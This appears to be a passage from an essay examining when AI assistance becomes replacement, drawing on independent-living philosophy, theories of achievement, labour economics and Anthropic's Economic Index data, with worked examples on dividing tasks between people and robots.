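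*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender on a single occasion. In cognitive offloading, a person gives part of a task to a tool and still judges the result. In cognitive surrender, a term from Shaw and Nave, the tool's answer replaces the person's own judgement. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with an optional AI assistant and varied whether its advice was right. Accurate advice improved people's results, while faulty advice made them worse than with no assistant. Consulting the assistant raised people's confidence even when it led them to a wrong answer.

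This is good evidence that people often fail to check, but checking doesn't always preserve a skill. A programmer might read every generated line carefully and still forget how to write one. Freire and colleagues also describe an experiment in which drivers who followed spoken and visual directions did worse on orientation and route recognition than drivers with paper maps. The drivers who followed directions had handed over only the navigation, and that loss matters only if they will ever need to find the way alone.

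Freire and colleagues conclude that deciding whether delegation amounts to harmful displacement requires studying its effects on people over time. A reward given when the task ends can include at most a sign of those effects, such as whether the person checked anything.

### Independence as control over help

The independent-living movement grew out of disability activism in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. Its central claim is that independence means having control over one's life and the help one receives, rather than doing things unaided. Adolf Ratzka, who helped bring the movement to Sweden, described the aim as having the same choices and control in everyday life as non-disabled people.

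A common example is a person who needs two hours to get dressed alone and is then too late or too tired to go out. With an assistant, they dress in fifteen minutes and leave for work. By the work test, the assistant has replaced them, but on the independent-living view they have become more independent, because they decide when to dress, what to wear and how to spend the day. This view also fits the trial in which people with motor impairments felt more independent when a robot fed them.

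The view explains why the work test fails for the wheelchair. The test divides the work between the person and the machine, so its result depends on where the boundary between them lies. If the chair counts as part of the person, its motor does none of the work in the person's place. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) discusses how tools can move this boundary, as when a skilled craftsman uses specialised tools. It suggests locating the boundary statistically, as the set of variables through which a person and their surroundings affect each other.

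A language model that writes a letter is harder to treat as part of its user than a wheelchair steered by joystick. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an AI assistant as an agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, and argues that such systems aren't merely external parts of the user's mind. A wheelchair has a plan of its own if it selects the route, but not if it responds only to the joystick, even though the motor does the same work in both cases.

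Control can be hard to exercise, however. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) describes an older person who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten it, be confused, have side effects, or have refused it on purpose. A robot that respects the person's control should accept a deliberate refusal, but a reminder would help someone who forgot. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) examines whether older adults with cognitive decline and their family caregivers might accept agents that help the older adults be more independent. Its findings suggest that the agent's role needs to change as the boundaries between the people involved change. Defenders of the independent-living view can answer that people may also have help with deciding, as long as the decision remains theirs.

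Staying in control of an agent also takes attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The employees are formally in charge of this work but can't examine most of it. For them, the result of the decision test depends on whether a choice counts as theirs when they had the authority to make it but never looked at it.

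The independent-living view is strongest when doing a task unaided is a burden that keeps the person from what they want to do. It gives less guidance when the person wants to do the task itself because, as with empowerment, a robot that fills the coffee machine on command leaves them just as much in control as one that lets them fill it.

### Activities people value for the doing

Philosophers who write about achievement address cases that an account based on control leaves out. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently produces some result, and that part of its value comes from the exercise of will and reason that the difficulty demands. On this account, a student who submits a problem the assistant solved has the right answer but hasn't achieved anything, even if they freely chose the help.

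The account also raises a problem for bottleneck help, because the agent usually does the hardest step. This is fine for coffee, since the person mainly wants to get past the jar. But a climber may be stuck at one difficult move that makes the route worth climbing. A robot that lifts the climber over that move does only a small share of the work but spoils the climb. Carrying the climber's bag to the foot of the cliff would save more effort and leave the achievement intact.

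In *Games* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen describes striving play, in which a player takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Someone doing a crossword wants to fill in the last word, but telling them the word would defeat the purpose. A robot that infers goals from behaviour is likely to tell them the word, because the player's actions all aim at the finished puzzle.

*Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), by John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, extends the concern to jobs. As machines do more, a workplace can keep producing valuable things while the workers contribute too little to count the results as their own achievements. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap and compare it to the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve the blame.

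These accounts explain much that the independent-living view doesn't, but they don't justify making people struggle. Nguyen's player chooses the obstacle, whereas a person with a weak grip didn't choose theirs and may see the jar as only a nuisance. Difficulty also depends on the person. Filling the machine is easy for most people and would hardly count as an achievement, but someone recovering from a stroke may be proud of it for weeks. A designer therefore can't tell from the task alone whether its difficulty is worth preserving. Some people also enjoy easy work, such as watering plants, and they lose that enjoyment when a robot does it, even though the work wasn't an achievement.

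Doing the work oneself can also matter to the recipient, as with the condolence letter. The friend values the letter partly because somebody sat down and thought about their loss, and a generated letter with the same words would be misleading evidence of that effort. The help still passes the endorsement test because the writer endorses it, and none of the six tests depends on what the friend thinks.

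### Automating one person's task and augmenting another's

Economists study a similar problem in whole occupations. When a machine takes over some tasks in a job, the worker's remaining labour can become more or less valuable. Autor and Thompson argue that this depends on whether the machine takes the more expert tasks or the less expert ones.

Computers took over a good deal of routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept counting and stocking.

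| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are typical wages adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson explain the contrast by who can do the remaining work. Fewer people can do a job that is mainly solving problems, so its pay rises and employment falls, whereas more people can do one that is mainly counting boxes. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations, so the contrast between these two is unlikely to be a coincidence. They acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs, that clerks became more productive and fewer of them could meet all the demand.

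It is hard to say whether computers assisted the accounting clerks. Those who stayed did more expert work and earned more, but the number of clerks fell by half a million.

The explanation holds only if each worker does all the tasks left in the job. An assistive robot changes a person's activities in a similar way. Two robots that each do half the work can leave people with very different activities, because one may take the hard steps and leave a routine that almost anyone could manage, while the other takes the easy steps and leaves the challenge.

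Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, go further and argue that the distinction between automation and augmentation isn't useful. Their model has a job with two tasks. Only skilled workers can do the first one well, while anyone can do the second. If a machine takes over the first task and firms adopt it, total pay for the work becomes

2α(1 − β)(1 − c)

where α is the number of workers, β the share of productivity lost when no single worker does both tasks, and c the cost of the machine per unit of output. Each worker has two hours. Suppose there are three workers, one of them skilled, with β = 0.4 and c = 0.3. Total pay is then 2 × 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 2.52, or 0.84 each. If the skilled worker earned 1 before and the other two earned 0.6 elsewhere, the machine lowers one person's pay by 0.16 and raises the pay of two others by 0.24 each.

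Agrawal and colleagues write that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation," and their real example is London taxi drivers. Most drivers studied for three to four years to memorise the city's streets, and phones now give anyone the route. Taxi drivers' earnings fell, while services such as Uber let almost anyone with a car do similar work.

They are right that the label depends on whose work one looks at, but the distinction is still useful if one says who is being assisted or replaced. A robot that cooks for a disabled person may assist that person and replace a care worker. Sometimes the people replaced are those who would otherwise have been hired. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviews can't show how common this is elsewhere, but they show why asking only current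 users would miss some effects.

### Classifying use from conversations

In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic has tried to apply the economists' distinction to individual conversations. Anthropic (2026), in the March report *Learning curves*, sorts conversations into five types and groups them as automation or augmentation:

- In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document. This counts as automation.
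- In a feedback loop, the user asks for a result and then for changes, such as a more casual email. This also counts as automation.
- In task iteration, validation and learning, the user works on something with Claude, has their own work checked, or asks for explanations. These count as augmentation.

An earlier Anthropic report found that augmentation made up just over half of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. Automated use dominated where developers had built Claude into their own software.

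This classification is useful because it works on a million conversations at once and can track changes from month to month. But it describes only the style of the exchange. A request to solve a homework problem is directive whether it comes from a student avoiding practice or a teacher preparing an answer sheet. The classification also doesn't depend on whether users could have done the task themselves or wanted to.

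People can also make the same kind of thing in quite different ways. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations that produced a blog post or article. The median conversation had 13 rounds of exchange in Claude's chat and Cowork products, but only a single human prompt in Claude Code. A label for the output, such as "AI helps people write articles", would hide this difference.

The June report illustrates another difficulty for the work test, which is that a person can contribute more and still be responsible for a smaller part of the whole. In conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn as in those from the worst-paid group, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Claude's total output was therefore about twice as large. If users' messages were equally long in both groups, users in the better-paid group wrote more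 text but a smaller share of the total.

The same report linked conversations to a survey of about 9,700 users. People who delegated more were about as likely as others to report learning more with AI, and more likely to report that AI had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skill. By the endorsement test, AI is assisting many heavy delegators rather than replacing them, but applying the skill test would require measuring their skills directly.

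The index has also produced predictions like those of Autor and Thompson. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* (2026) reports that travel agents would lose planning to AI and keep mostly ticketing and payments, while property managers would lose accounting and keep contract negotiations. These projections are based on the tasks people bring to Claude, and nobody has yet observed these changes in either job.

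### Degrees without a line

Perhaps assisting shades into replacing. Suppose that one robot loosens a jar's lid by one degree and the person turns it the rest of the way. A second robot turns it two degrees, a third turns it three, and so on until the last one opens the jar completely. The first robot clearly assists the person and the last one clearly replaces them, even though no single degree turns help into replacement.

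Researchers who evaluate software often take this approach. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) distinguishes assistance, in which a person keeps control and automates some well-defined parts, from autonomy, in which the technology does the task independently. It places autonomy on a spectrum that includes systems that work alone while a person watches and can stop them. A spectrum is convenient for designers because a reward can take into account the degree of autonomy as easily as a number of minutes.

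The argument from small steps convincingly shows that each test lacks a sharp threshold, but not that all six tests measure the same thing. The condolence letter, for example, ranks high on the agent's share of the work but low on lost skill. *Human-AI Collaboration* describes an agent with low autonomy and high initiative, which only comments on a writer's claims but does so without being asked. It could annoy a writer far more than an agent that drafts a whole section on request, even though a single scale of autonomy would place the commenting agent further from replacement.

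Replacement comes in degrees, along several dimensions. Reducing these to one number, such as a level on the Human Agency Scale, requires weighting them, and people disagree about the weights. For example, a wheelchair user might give physical work no weight, while a climber might give it nearly all the weight.

### Ranking ways to divide the work

A reward function may not need a line between assisting and replacing. In the coffee task, either the robot or the person can do each of three steps, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to divide the work. If the robot knew how a person ranked these eight, it could choose the highest-ranked one available without having to decide whether it counted as assistance.

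This handles most of the disagreement in the table. The wheelchair user can put the motor's work at the top, and the person who likes filling the machine can put that step on their own side. It also fits the view of Ding and colleagues, who object to making substitution the default regardless of its long-term effects, but not to automation itself. They think near-complete delegation can be right for routine tasks that carry little risk and are easy to undo.

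A ranking isn't quite enough, because help can fail. Suppose that two people both prefer filling the machine themselves to having the robot fill it, and both prefer either to having no coffee. One would score these results 9, 7 and 0, and the other 9, 8 and 0. If the person spoils the coffee with probability p and the robot never does, the first person should fill the machine when

9 × (1 − p) > 7

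which holds for p below about 0.22. For the second person the limit is about 0.11. At p = 0.15 the robot should leave the step to the first and do it for the second, although their rankings are identical. The robot needs to know how strongly people prefer one division to another, and they may find that hard to put into numbers.

Dividing the task is again a problem, because someone has to list the steps before anyone can rank them. If the designer treats opening the jar as one step, a person who would like to give the lid its last turn can't say so. Splitting every task into smaller steps soon gives too many options, since ten steps can already be divided between the person and the agent in 1,024 ways. An agent could ask about a few of these, but it would have to guess about the rest.

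One person's ranking also can't settle what is fair to other people. The letter-writer may rank the generated letter first, while the grieving friend would have preferred three clumsy sentences in the writer's own words. A manager may prefer agents to new staff, and the applicants would disagree. The student's ranking also differs between the night of the homework and after the exam, and someone has to judge which ranking should count.

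Some people therefore still need a line between assisting and replacing, though it doesn't have to reflect a deep distinction. A teacher who lets children use calculators only after they have learned to add needs a rule that a class can understand and a parent can check. A person who tells a robot never to touch the shirt buttons needs a similarly clear rule. The line can be slightly arbitrary, like a speed limit, because its purpose is to make a promise easy to keep and a breach easy to notice. If the robot's reward allows every consideration to be traded against every other, the person has no guarantee that it will leave the buttons alone.
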